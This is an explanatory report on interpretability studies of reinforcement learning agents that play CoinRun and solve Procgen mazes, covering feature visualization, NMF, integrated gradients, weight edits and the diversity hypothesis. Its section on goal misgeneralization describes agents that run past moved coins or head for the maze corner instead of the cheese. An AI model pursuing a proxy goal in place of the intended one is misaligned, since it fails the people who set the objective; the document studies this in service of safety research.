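# Goal-related features inside reinforcement learning agents that play CoinRun and solve mazes

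## The two games, the trained networks and the question asked of them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and occasionally receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more frequent. In most current work the agent is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. The designers choose the reward but do not write a goal into the network, so they have to find out after training what the agent is aiming for.

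To find out what a trained agent is pursuing, researchers can watch it and name the place or thing it seems to be heading for, or they can look inside its network for quantities that respond to whatever earned the reward. They have done both with small networks that play simple video games, and have found features that respond to the coin in CoinRun and to a piece of cheese in a maze game.

Most of the evidence comes from two networks. One plays CoinRun, a platform game. A team of interpretability researchers (people who study how neural networks work internally) trained and analyzed it in 2020. The other steers a mouse through mazes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, searched its internals for goals.

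### The rules of CoinRun and the maze

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to measure how well an agent plays levels it has never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a side-scrolling level. A single coin lies next to a wall at the far right, with saws, pacing enemies, boxes and pits in between. Touching a hazard kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin, and the level ends when the character takes the coin, dies, or uses up 1,000 time steps. The view stays centered on the character, so the coin appears only near the end of a level, and always from the right.

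A program builds each CoinRun level from a random number, the seed, and can build as many levels as anyone wants. This procedural generation is meant to stop the network from memorising levels. Cobbe and colleagues showed how strong that tendency is by training one type of network on level sets of different sizes. After training on 100 levels, it solved over 99 per cent of those levels and about 67 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, both figures were about 98 per cent. An agent that keeps meeting new levels needs to recognise saws and pits wherever they appear. It is less clear that it needs to recognise the coin, because the generator varies nearly everything else in a level but leaves the coin at the right-hand end.

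CoinRun later became the first of sixteen games in the Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released as a shared test of generalization in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The original game shows the character's horizontal and vertical speed through the shades of two small squares in the top left of the picture. The Procgen version leaves out these squares, which makes the game harder for a network that receives one still picture at a time.

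The maze game is also part of Procgen. The player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right and is rewarded only for reaching the one piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the picture shows the whole maze at once. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which in effect starts with separate cells and removes the walls between them one by one, skipping any wall whose removal would create a loop, so exactly one path joins any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. If the cheese is off the path to the top-right corner, the paths to the cheese and the corner start out the same and split at one square, called the decision square. Mazes with the cheese on the path to the corner have no decision square.

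According to *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, squares in these mazes with two even coordinates are always open, squares with two odd coordinates are always wall, and only the other squares vary randomly. A network trained only on these mazes could come to depend on that pattern, and a feature found in it might not carry over to mazes built differently.

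In the standard game, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks with the cheese restricted to part of the maze. For network number *n*, they placed it on a random free square within the top-right *n*×*n* region. Mini and colleagues worked mainly on the network with *n* = 5. During its training, the cheese's position varied a little between mazes but was always in that corner.

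### From picture to action

Both networks receive a 64×64-pixel picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window across these grids. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of weights, adds the results and writes the sum into a new grid. Each set of weights produces its own grid, called a channel, and each number in a channel is called an activation. Because the weights are the same at every position, a channel that responds to a coin in one part of the picture also tends to respond to a coin elsewhere.

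The maze network belongs to the IMPALA family of designs, named after an earlier training system. Researchers still use these designs, and *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) includes one with 15 convolutional layers and 15 action outputs. Its first layer has 48 channels. Each channel uses a 3×3 window over three colour grids, which requires 27 weights plus one added constant, so the layer has only 1,344 adjustable numbers.

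Later layers do the same to the previous layer's channels. Between these layers, one step sets negative numbers to zero and another, called pooling, shrinks the grids by summarising neighbouring activations. The last few layers are dense, meaning every output can depend on every input, so they can combine information from distant parts of the picture. A forward pass is one complete run of this calculation, from picture to output.

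The maze network has three blocks, each with one convolutional layer followed by two residual pairs of convolutional layers, which makes fifteen convolutional layers in all. Each pair computes a correction $f(x)$ and adds it to its input $x$, giving $x + f(x)$, so information can travel past the pair unchanged. Mini and colleagues did most of their work on the activations after the first residual addition in the second block, where there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Each activation covers roughly one and a half maze squares in each direction. These channels still preserve position because each convolution spreads information only a short way. A pixel in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel.

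The people who built the CoinRun network also started from IMPALA, but they wanted a network that was easier to interpret. They cut the number of convolutional layers to five and removed the residual connections, so that all the information the network uses has to pass through every layer.

In this report, a feature is a channel or a weighted combination of channels that responds to some property of the picture. An investigator chooses its label, such as "coin", after looking at examples, and the label can be wrong.

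### How reward shapes the network

Both networks are actor-critics, which means that they have two kinds of output. The policy, or actor, gives a probability to each available action, and the game program draws the next action from those probabilities. The value function, or critic, is a single number that estimates the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$$

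Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, 0.999 in both cases. CoinRun's only reward is for reaching the coin. If that reward is 1, the value function is the probability of reaching the coin, discounted for delay. A coin the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 0.90, and one it is certain to reach in 500 steps is worth about 0.61.

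The critic's job is to help train the actor. After a stretch of play, the training algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had estimated. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for actions that turned out better than expected, and the algorithm raises their probability. Both networks learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that keeps each of these adjustments small. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) sets out, PPO takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

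$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the setting for the maze network, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value in one round of updates.

Reward affects the agent only through these updates. It never appears in the picture the agent sees, and once training stops it has no further effect on what the agent does.

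| | CoinRun network | Maze network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 64×64 picture around the character | 64×64 picture of the whole maze |
| Size | 5 convolutional layers, then 3 dense layers | 15 convolutional layers; 3.5 million weights in all |
| Residual additions | none | two in each of three blocks |
| Memory of earlier pictures | none | none |
| Actions | 9, three of which do nothing | 5, spread over 15 outputs |
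| Training levels | new ones generated throughout | 100,000 |
| Training steps | about 2 billion | 200 million |
| Target during training | coin at the right-hand end | cheese in the top-right 5×5 region |

The network has 15 outputs for five actions because all Procgen games share one set of controls. In the maze, three outputs move the agent left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the other seven do nothing.

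Langosco and colleagues also trained their own CoinRun agents, using the Procgen version of the game and the larger IMPALA architecture. Their results on moved coins come from those agents, but the 2020 team found its object features in the smaller network in the table. Relating the features to the behaviour therefore means comparing two different agents that learned nearly the same game.

### Objectives and goal misgeneralization

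The intended objective is what the agent is rewarded for in training, which is taking the coin in CoinRun or reaching the cheese in the mazes. The behavioural objective is what the agent appears to pursue, judging by its actions. The two can be impossible to tell apart in training. For example, an agent that runs to the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level earns the same reward as one that runs to the coin.

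Langosco and colleagues informally describe goal misgeneralization as follows. An agent trained to maximise a reward $R$ is placed in an environment that differs from the training environment. It earns little reward there because, although it still acts capably, it appears to optimise a different reward $R'$. $R$ is the intended objective and $R'$ is the behavioural objective. The standard example is their CoinRun agent, which generally runs past a coin that has been moved and continues to the end of the level. The maze agent, which sometimes skips the cheese and heads for the top-right corner, is a less clear example. An agent that fell into the first pit or got stuck against a wall would show a different kind of failure, a loss of capability.

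That definition depends heavily on the words "capably" and "appears", which Langosco and colleagues tried to make exact. Their formal version compares two explanations of a recorded path. Either an agent was optimising some reward function, or a "device" was following a fixed table of reactions with no target. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and the path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for one that led efficiently to the goal's former location and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random.

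They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun and the maze, the behavioural objective is therefore a hypothesis that people formed by watching the agent, and more than one may fit. For example, "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" predict the same run through any ordinary level. Even the formal version uses only the agent's path, so it would give the same result for two networks that behaved alike but had nothing in common inside.

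### Responding, influencing and pursuing

Examining the network's internals might answer questions that watching the agent cannot, but only if the investigator is clear about what has been found. Suppose a channel in the maze network has high activations wherever the cheese is, and someone labels it "cheese". That person is claiming that the channel responds to the cheese itself, rather than to a colour or shape that other things could share. Pictures are enough to check this claim, if they are varied enough.

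A channel can respond to cheese without affecting the network's output, since later layers may give it almost no weight. Testing whether a feature influences the output requires changing the activations or the weights and observing the effect. It also matters which output changes, because a trained agent acts on its policy alone. In both networks the actor and the critic share all of their convolutional layers, so a coin feature could raise the value estimate without changing the policy. An investigator who looked only at the value function would not notice that the policy had stayed the same.

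Pursuit is a claim about the agent as a whole: an agent pursues the cheese if it would go to the cheese wherever the cheese was. A feature can influence the policy without the agent pursuing the object that the feature responds to. For example, a feature that responds to saws should strongly influence any competent CoinRun agent, but the agent does not pursue saws. Similarly, an agent that is really running towards the wall might use the coin as a landmark showing that the end of the level is close. The direct test of pursuit is to move the object, and the result may differ between levels. An agent could also pursue cheese reliably without a single clear cheese feature, using information spread over a hundred channels that no one would think to label.

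Ordinary training levels do little to separate these claims, because the coin or the cheese is always where the agent would go anyway. The question for both networks is whether a feature that responds to the object affects the policy because of that response, and whether the agent still heads for the object when it appears somewhere new.

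## How object features were extracted from the CoinRun agent

The team that built the CoinRun network looked for features in the third of its five convolutional layers, because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. Earlier layers seemed to respond mostly to particular combinations of colours, and later layers to mixtures of objects that the team could not separate. The third layer has 32 channels, and each of its activations depends on a patch of 24×24 pixels, large enough to contain a coin or a saw and some of its surroundings.

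The features that responded to objects were easier to extract from a network with five convolutional layers, because nearly all of them were in one layer. In a network with 12 convolutional layers, they were scattered over several layers, among other features that made little sense.

### Synthesising a picture for each feature

Gradient-based feature visualization is a standard way to find out what a feature responds to, by constructing an image that activates it as strongly as possible. The method starts with random noise and calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the chosen activation. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats these steps many times, keeping the network's weights fixed.

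The main advantage of synthesising a picture is that it should contain only what raises the activation. Photographs of floppy ears nearly always contain a dog too, so a feature that responds to ears is hard to tell from one that responds to dogs. A synthesised picture can show the ears without the dog. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) relied on the technique for this reason. The technique worked well on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, and produced pictures that looked like ears, snouts and fur.

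On the CoinRun network it produced shapeless clouds of colour. Only the first layer, which does simple arithmetic on the pixels, gave pictures comparable to GoogLeNet's. The team tried four kinds of remedy, and none of them noticeably improved the results:

- They shifted the picture by a few random pixels between steps, so that only patterns that survive such shifts could build up. Both larger and smaller shifts failed. Researchers often rotate and rescale the picture as well, but this suits CoinRun less, because the game always draws its scenes at the same angle and scale.
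- The clouds tended towards extreme colours, such as pure red or black. A penalty on large activations in the first layer shrank the area of extreme colour but did not otherwise help.
- They changed what the picture had to achieve. One attempt aimed for an exaggerated version of the layer's response to a real observation, and another for a strong response from a combination of channels.
- They retrained the network on more varied pictures. In one version of the game a program generated new artwork for the objects, and in others the team added random noise. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to pictures altered to mislead it.

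The team explains that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can play well by detecting a few small arrangements of pixels that, within the game, occur only on a coin or a saw. Among all possible pictures, however, many meaningless patterns also contain those arrangements, and the search for a strong activation finds these patterns. The retraining experiments do not clearly support this explanation, since more varied pictures should have made the shortcuts less useful. The team responds that even the altered versions could be solved with shortcuts.

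Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) had run into the same difficulty with Atari games in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tried blurring, random shifts, rotation, scaling and cropping, and still got pictures unlike anything in the games. They concluded that the networks' features were too simple to reconstruct a meaningful picture from. They then trained a second network on 10,000 frames of play to generate game-like pictures, and searched only among those. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they searched for frames in which the agent gave a particular action the highest value. Whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed a submarine low on oxygen, even though the only sensible action then is to go up. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

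The failure is not universal, however. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) synthesised pictures for networks that had learned Seaquest through different training algorithms. The picture for the Rainbow network showed the seabed and the submarine's position, while the one for DQN, an older algorithm, showed nothing recognisable. Both networks had the same convolutional design and played the same game, so a visually simple game cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is loose, though, because it rests on a few examples and the two networks' outputs have different meanings.

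### Using real observations instead

The CoinRun team sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play, spaced far enough apart to avoid near-duplicates, and ran them through the network. They could then show the observations that activated any given feature most. This method resembles Rupprecht and colleagues' solution but restricts the search further, to observations that occurred in the game.

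Before choosing pictures, the team combined the 32 channels into a smaller number of candidate features with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They arranged the activations in a large table $A$. It has 32 columns, one for each channel, and one row for each position in each observation. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\ H \ge 0$$

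The investigator chooses the number of features, $k$. $H$ then has $k$ rows, called the NMF directions, and each row has 32 weights, one per channel. Each row of $W$ gives the strength of every direction at one position in one observation. The algorithm fits $W$ and $H$ to minimize the approximation's squared error. For example, if two channels always rise together, one direction with weight on both can represent the pair.

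No entry in $W$ or $H$ may be negative, so directions cannot cancel each other out. This suits the activations, which are never negative because the network sets negative numbers to zero. The restriction makes the approximation less efficient, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found that it seemed to make the directions more meaningful. That paper factorized each photograph separately, whereas the CoinRun team factorized thousands of observations together, so each direction is the same combination of channels in every frame. The factorization ignores where in the picture each row came from, so shuffling the rows would give the same directions.

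For each direction, the team then found the positions where it was strongest and cut out the patch of the observation around each one. They limited the number of patches from the same position to avoid repetition. Someone looked at the patches and labeled the direction.

With 16 directions, four of the labels were "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle", "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "agent or enemy moving right". The other twelve described scenery, such as the ends of platforms, the edges of boxes, a step, the edge of the screen, and short and long left-facing walls. One of these twelve labels ended in a question mark. Most directions put nearly all their weight on a single channel, so the coin direction is nearly identical to one of the layer's 32 channels.

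Such and colleagues had used patches similarly on an Atari network. While watching its activations during play, they noticed a neuron that seemed to respond to submarines in Seaquest. They then collected the patches that activated it most and found submarines in them. They used the patches to check a guess they had already made, whereas in CoinRun the labels came from the patches themselves.

A label based on a feature's strongest examples can be wrong about its weaker ones. Every patch shown for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contains a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw on them. A small extra response to buzzsaws is enough to put them in all the top examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists such "interpretability illusions" among the problems with this labeling method, which is still common.

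Real observations also make it hard to separate an object from its usual surroundings, a problem that synthesised pictures were supposed to avoid. Every coin in the sample stood at the right-hand end of a level, so the patches cannot show whether the feature responds only to the coin or partly to what is always near it. When Koch, Langosco and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2021 with moved coins, they found no direction that responded to coins independently of their surroundings.

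### A second meaning for the coin feature

Choosing the strongest patches from anywhere in the picture can also hide part of what a feature does. Objects can appear anywhere in a photograph, but CoinRun observations have a fixed layout, with the character in the centre and its speed in two small squares at the top left. A feature might respond to one thing in the middle of the picture and to something unrelated in the corner. If one response is stronger, all the top patches will show that response and miss the other.

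The team therefore made a version of the display that shows, at each position, a patch from the observation that activated the feature most there, with a limit on how often the same observation can appear. The patches form a mosaic with the same layout as the game screen, and they fade out where the feature responds only weakly.

In the mosaic for the coin direction, most of the left half is blank because coins never appear there. The exception is the top-left corner, which contains white squares. The feature responds strongly to the horizontal speed square when it is white, which means the character is moving right at full speed.

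The layer's weights are the same at every position, so a channel tuned to a coin also responds to similar pixels in the corner that shows the agent's speed. The dense layers near the output can treat each position differently, so the network could use one channel for both the coin and the speed without confusing them. The label "coin" is therefore accurate for only part of the picture. The feature's strongest activation over the whole picture would be high whenever the agent ran right at full speed, with or without a coin in view.

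*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cautions against putting features into words. GoogLeNet has several features that one might label "floppy ear", but they differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. A short label omits those differences, and in CoinRun it could also omit a second object that the feature detects.

### Dividing the value estimate among activations

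Patches show what a feature responds to but not whether the response affects the rest of the network. The team tested this with attribution, which divides an output of the network among the activations that contributed to it. They mostly applied it to the value function.

The network's calculation splits in two at the chosen layer. For an observation $x$,

$$V(x) = F(A(x))$$

where $A(x)$ now stands for the layer's activations on that one observation, and $F$ is everything the network does with them to produce the value estimate. The obvious way to measure an activation's contribution is to ask how much $F$ would change if the activation rose slightly, and to multiply that rate, the gradient, by the size of the activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used this method, and it is exact when $F$ is a plain weighted sum.

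Because neural networks are nonlinear, the gradient describes only what happens close to the current activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Something similar could happen in CoinRun if a coin had already raised the value estimate to its maximum.

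Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline and raises all the inputs together in a straight line to their actual values. It measures the gradient all along the way instead of only at the end. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to pixels and other inputs. The CoinRun team applied it to the activations of the hidden layer, with a baseline at which every activation is zero:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

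Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real activations). The gradient $\nabla F$ has one entry for each activation, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The result is one number for each activation in the layer, so it shows which channels contributed and at which positions.

These numbers add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the network's value estimate and the estimate it would give with the whole layer at zero. This is because the change in $F$ on each tiny step along the line is a sum of terms, one for each activation, and the method adds each term to that activation's number.

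A function with two activations shows the difference between the methods. Let $F(a_1, a_2) = a_1 a_2$, with $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 3$, so the output is 6. The gradient is $a_2 = 3$ with respect to $a_1$ and $a_1 = 2$ with respect to $a_2$. Gradient times activation gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $a_1$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$ for $a_2$. These add up to 12, but they should add up to the output, 6.

With integrated gradients, the activations at point $\alpha$ on the line are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so the gradients are $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. Their averages from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ are 1.5 and 1. Multiplying these averages by the original activations gives $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ and $1 \times 3 = 3$, which do add up to 6.

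In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. The CoinRun team used ten, at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2$ and so on up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and advised checking the total. In the toy case, ten equally weighted points give 3.3 for each activation and a total of 6.6, which is 10 per cent too high. The error for the real network would depend on how sharply $F$ curves.

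The choice of baseline affects how to interpret the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and represents an absence of signal, such as a black picture for an image classifier. In the CoinRun network, setting the layer to zero gives a value estimate about as large as the average one, so the attributions explain why an estimate is higher or lower than a fairly ordinary one. The team describes positive attributions as good news about the agent's chances of reaching the coin and negative ones as bad news.

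Attributions that add up to the right total may still be divided wrongly among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. At (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while another method with the same total, which economists use for sharing costs, assigns half to each. They say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still lists accurate and efficient attribution as an unsolved problem.

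The formula works for any output, including the policy's, but applying it to the value function gives evidence only about the critic, not about how the agent chooses actions.

### Which features matter to the value estimate

The team's final method combined the two techniques. They calculated value function attributions for a few thousand observations, arranged them in a table as before, and applied NMF to the attributions instead of the activations.

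They did this because a factorization preserves the large values in a table. Large activations come from features that respond often and strongly, including many that respond to scenery, while large attributions come from features whose responses change the value estimate. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already proposed factoring activations to show what a network detects and attributions to show what caused its output.

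Attributions can be negative, but NMF accepts only tables without negative numbers. The team therefore split each attribution into a positive part and a negative part, removed the minus signs from the negative parts, and added them to the table as extra rows. A saw that lowers the value estimate can then contribute to a direction, just as a coin that raises it can. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) get around the restriction differently. They look for features in language models with a variant of NMF that requires only one of the two smaller tables to be non-negative.

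In one example, factorizing the attributions gave four directions, labeled "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". The first four directions in the list from the activations were a short left-facing wall, the speed squares or the left edge of the screen, a long left-facing wall, and the left end of a platform. Factorizing the attributions removed the scenery and left mostly things that kill the character or earn the reward.

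The investigators improved their choice of which features to examine, but they still labeled them by looking at patches, so the weaknesses of that method remained. For example, the label "agent or enemy moving right" covers two things with very different roles in the game, and the patches gave no reason to choose between them.

For the full display, the team gave each of eight directions a colour and drew its attributions as circles over the game picture, with larger circles for larger attributions. They could then step through a recording of the agent's play and see which objects raised or lowered the value estimate in each frame. The display later helped them find moments when the network responded to objects that were not there, and choose which weights to edit.

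### Reading the attributions

The attributions were concentrated in very few places. In the example with four directions, the ten largest combinations of position and direction made up more than 80 per cent of the total absolute attribution. The team thought this might be another result of the network identifying objects by small arrangements of pixels, since a few activations would then be enough to register a saw. They spread each attribution over neighbouring positions to make the circles easier to compare by eye, although this made it less clear exactly where each attribution came from.

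Attributions were least reliable in unusual frames, which an investigator looking for errors would most want to understand. When something caused the network to give an extreme output, most of the features could have large positive and large negative attributions at once, and the team had no good explanation for this. Much of the attribution in such frames also fell outside the chosen directions, possibly because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames have little influence on which directions it finds. The team showed this attribution as a separate "residual".

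Even in ordinary frames, some attributions had surprising signs. Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, as expected. But in the same four-direction example, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it, although nothing about the game suggests that any part of a buzzsaw is good for the agent.

The team's best guess was collinearity, which occurs when quantities vary together so closely that their separate effects are hard to tell apart. Examples are the neighbouring pixels of a buzzsaw, and the coin and long wall that always appear together at the end of the level.

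They explained the effect with an invented example. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 per cent for the long wall, or it could add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both give a rise of 2 per cent in every training level, so the reward would not steer training towards either one. In the second network, the attributions would show the wall lowering the value estimate, even though a long wall at the end of a level always means that the coin is close.

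The same reasoning applies to the coin. If $c$ is the amount for the coin and $w$ the amount for the wall, training determines only that $c + w = 2$. A network with $c = -1$ and $w = 3$ would do equally well, but the coin's attribution would be negative. The CoinRun network's coin feature normally had a positive attribution, which makes that solution unlikely. But the size of the attribution could be due in large part to chance, and its being positive doesn't show how much the network also depends on the wall. The possible networks would give different value estimates only for an image with a coin but no wall, or a wall but no coin, and the training levels included no such images.

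## Testing the CoinRun labels by editing the network

If the agent uses the feature labeled "buzzsaw obstacle" to avoid buzzsaws, removing that feature should make it run into buzzsaws without otherwise changing how it plays. The CoinRun team tested two of its labels this way by editing the network's weights, letting the edited agents play, and counting their deaths by cause. The attributions had covered only the value function, but an agent's deaths depend on its actions, so this also tested the policy.

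### Removing a feature from the weights

Each feature is an NMF direction, a list $v$ of 32 weights, one for each channel in the third convolutional layer. The layer's activations at any one position are also a list of 32 numbers, $a$. To remove the feature, the team subtracted the part of $a$ that points along $v$:

$$Pa = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\|v\|^2}\,v, \qquad P = I - \frac{vv^{T}}{\|v\|^2}$$

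Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The matrix $P$ turns $v$ into zeros and doesn't change activations at right angles to $v$.

The team built $P$ into the weights of the fourth convolutional layer, which receives the third layer's output after pooling. The fourth layer has a 5×5 window, with a 32×32 table of weights linking incoming channels to outgoing ones at each of the 25 positions. Multiplying every table by $P$ has the same effect as subtracting the feature from the layer's input. The third layer still responds to buzzsaws, but that response no longer affects later layers, because the network has no residual connections that could carry it around the edit.

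Most of the directions are close to being single channels. If $v$ were exactly one channel, $P$ would set that channel to zero and change nothing else, which is equivalent to zeroing the 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights that take that channel as input. If $v$ also has a little weight on other channels, $P$ has a small side effect on them. For example, with two channels and $v = (10, 1)$, activations of $(5, 2)$ become about $(-0.1, 1.5)$, so the first channel almost disappears and the second loses a quarter of its strength. Most of the team's edits therefore came close to deleting one channel, along with anything else the network used that channel for.

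### What killed the edited agents

The team ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of every failure. They also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
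| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common, while other failures stayed the same or fell slightly. This is good evidence for the label. If the channel detected the ends of platforms and was active near buzzsaws only by coincidence, the edited agent should have had trouble with jumps in general.

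The other edit was less precise. Deaths from left-moving enemies rose about 29-fold and deaths from buzzsaws did not change, but deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from about 12 to 97 per 10,000 levels. The team points out that enemies can change direction, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted to them. The feature may also respond weakly to enemies moving right. The counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

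With invisible buzzsaws, the original network failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, compared with 12.76 per cent for the edited network with visible buzzsaws. The edit therefore caused only about 39 per cent of the extra deaths that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause. The team briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not cause more than about half of those deaths without damaging the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the direction labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

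The label "buzzsaw obstacle" was thus correct about what the channel contributes, but other parts of the network also detect buzzsaws. The labeled features did not show how much detection happened elsewhere, which the team learned only by comparing the edit with a game in which the buzzsaws were invisible.

### The missing test of the coin feature

Both features that the team removed detect hazards. The team did not report removing the coin feature, so the only label that refers to the intended objective was not tested this way.

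A coin edit would also have been harder to interpret. An agent that cannot detect the coin but keeps running right will still touch it at the end of an ordinary level, so an unchanged success rate would show only that the agent can manage without the feature when the coin is in its usual place. A lower success rate might not result from losing the coin signal, because the channel also responds to the square that shows the character's speed. The fourth layer uses the same weights at every position, so the edit would remove both signals. An investigator could avoid this by setting the channel to zero everywhere except in the top-left corner, where that square appears, but this means changing activations during play instead of weights.

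The most informative test would combine the edit with coins in unusual places, and use invisible coins for comparison, as the team did with buzzsaws. A member of the team suggested a related check in a comment on Koch, Langosco and colleagues' *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). If a coin adds less to the value estimate when it is somewhere new, either the coin feature is less active there or the later layers use it less. Measuring the feature's activation and attribution separately would show how much each contributes to the drop.

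### Frames in which the network detected something that was not there

The team also looked for mistakes that the network made without any editing. They searched recordings of play for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated, using a measure called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big(r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\big)$$

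The term in brackets compares each value estimate with the reward that followed plus the next estimate. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ gives less weight to later steps. If the value estimate jumps from 0.95 to 0.98 for one frame and then drops back, the advantage at that frame is about −0.03, as though the agent had just made a small mistake. An unusually large advantage in either direction can therefore be a sign of a faulty value estimate.

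The search found two frames with what the team called hallucinations. In one, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In the other, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mostly because the character, gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw was also in view. Each error lasted one time step and did not affect the agent's actions.

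These frames support the team's view that the network identifies objects by small arrangements of pixels. The frame with the yellow-brown shape is also the closest thing to a test of the coin feature, since it shows that something that only looks like a coin can raise the value estimate. But the shape was next to a wall, as real coins are, so the frame can't show whether looking like a coin would have been enough on its own. It also gives no evidence that the feature affects the policy.

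The team also traced some of the agent's deaths to objects it could not see. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory of earlier frames, so the agent steered too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another case, the platform where the agent was about to land had dropped below the edge of the picture.

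### The diversity hypothesis

The team found interpretable features only in networks trained on many levels, and mostly in the layer that detects objects. CoinRun's level generator varies how objects are arranged, but the game's small-scale visual patterns and rules, which the other layers would handle, are few and fixed.

This led the team to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training examples vary enough at that level. The team's reason for the "only if" part is that a network with too few examples can memorise them instead of learning features that apply more widely. The team regards the "if" part as a tendency, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

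They tested the hypothesis by training two networks on each of seven sets of levels, which ranged in size from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then independently scored eight features from every network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives the average for the two networks and, in the last column, the average and range of the four scores.

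| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 (4–53) |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 (6–23) |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 (10–21) |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 (24–45) |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 (54–90) |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 (75–90) |
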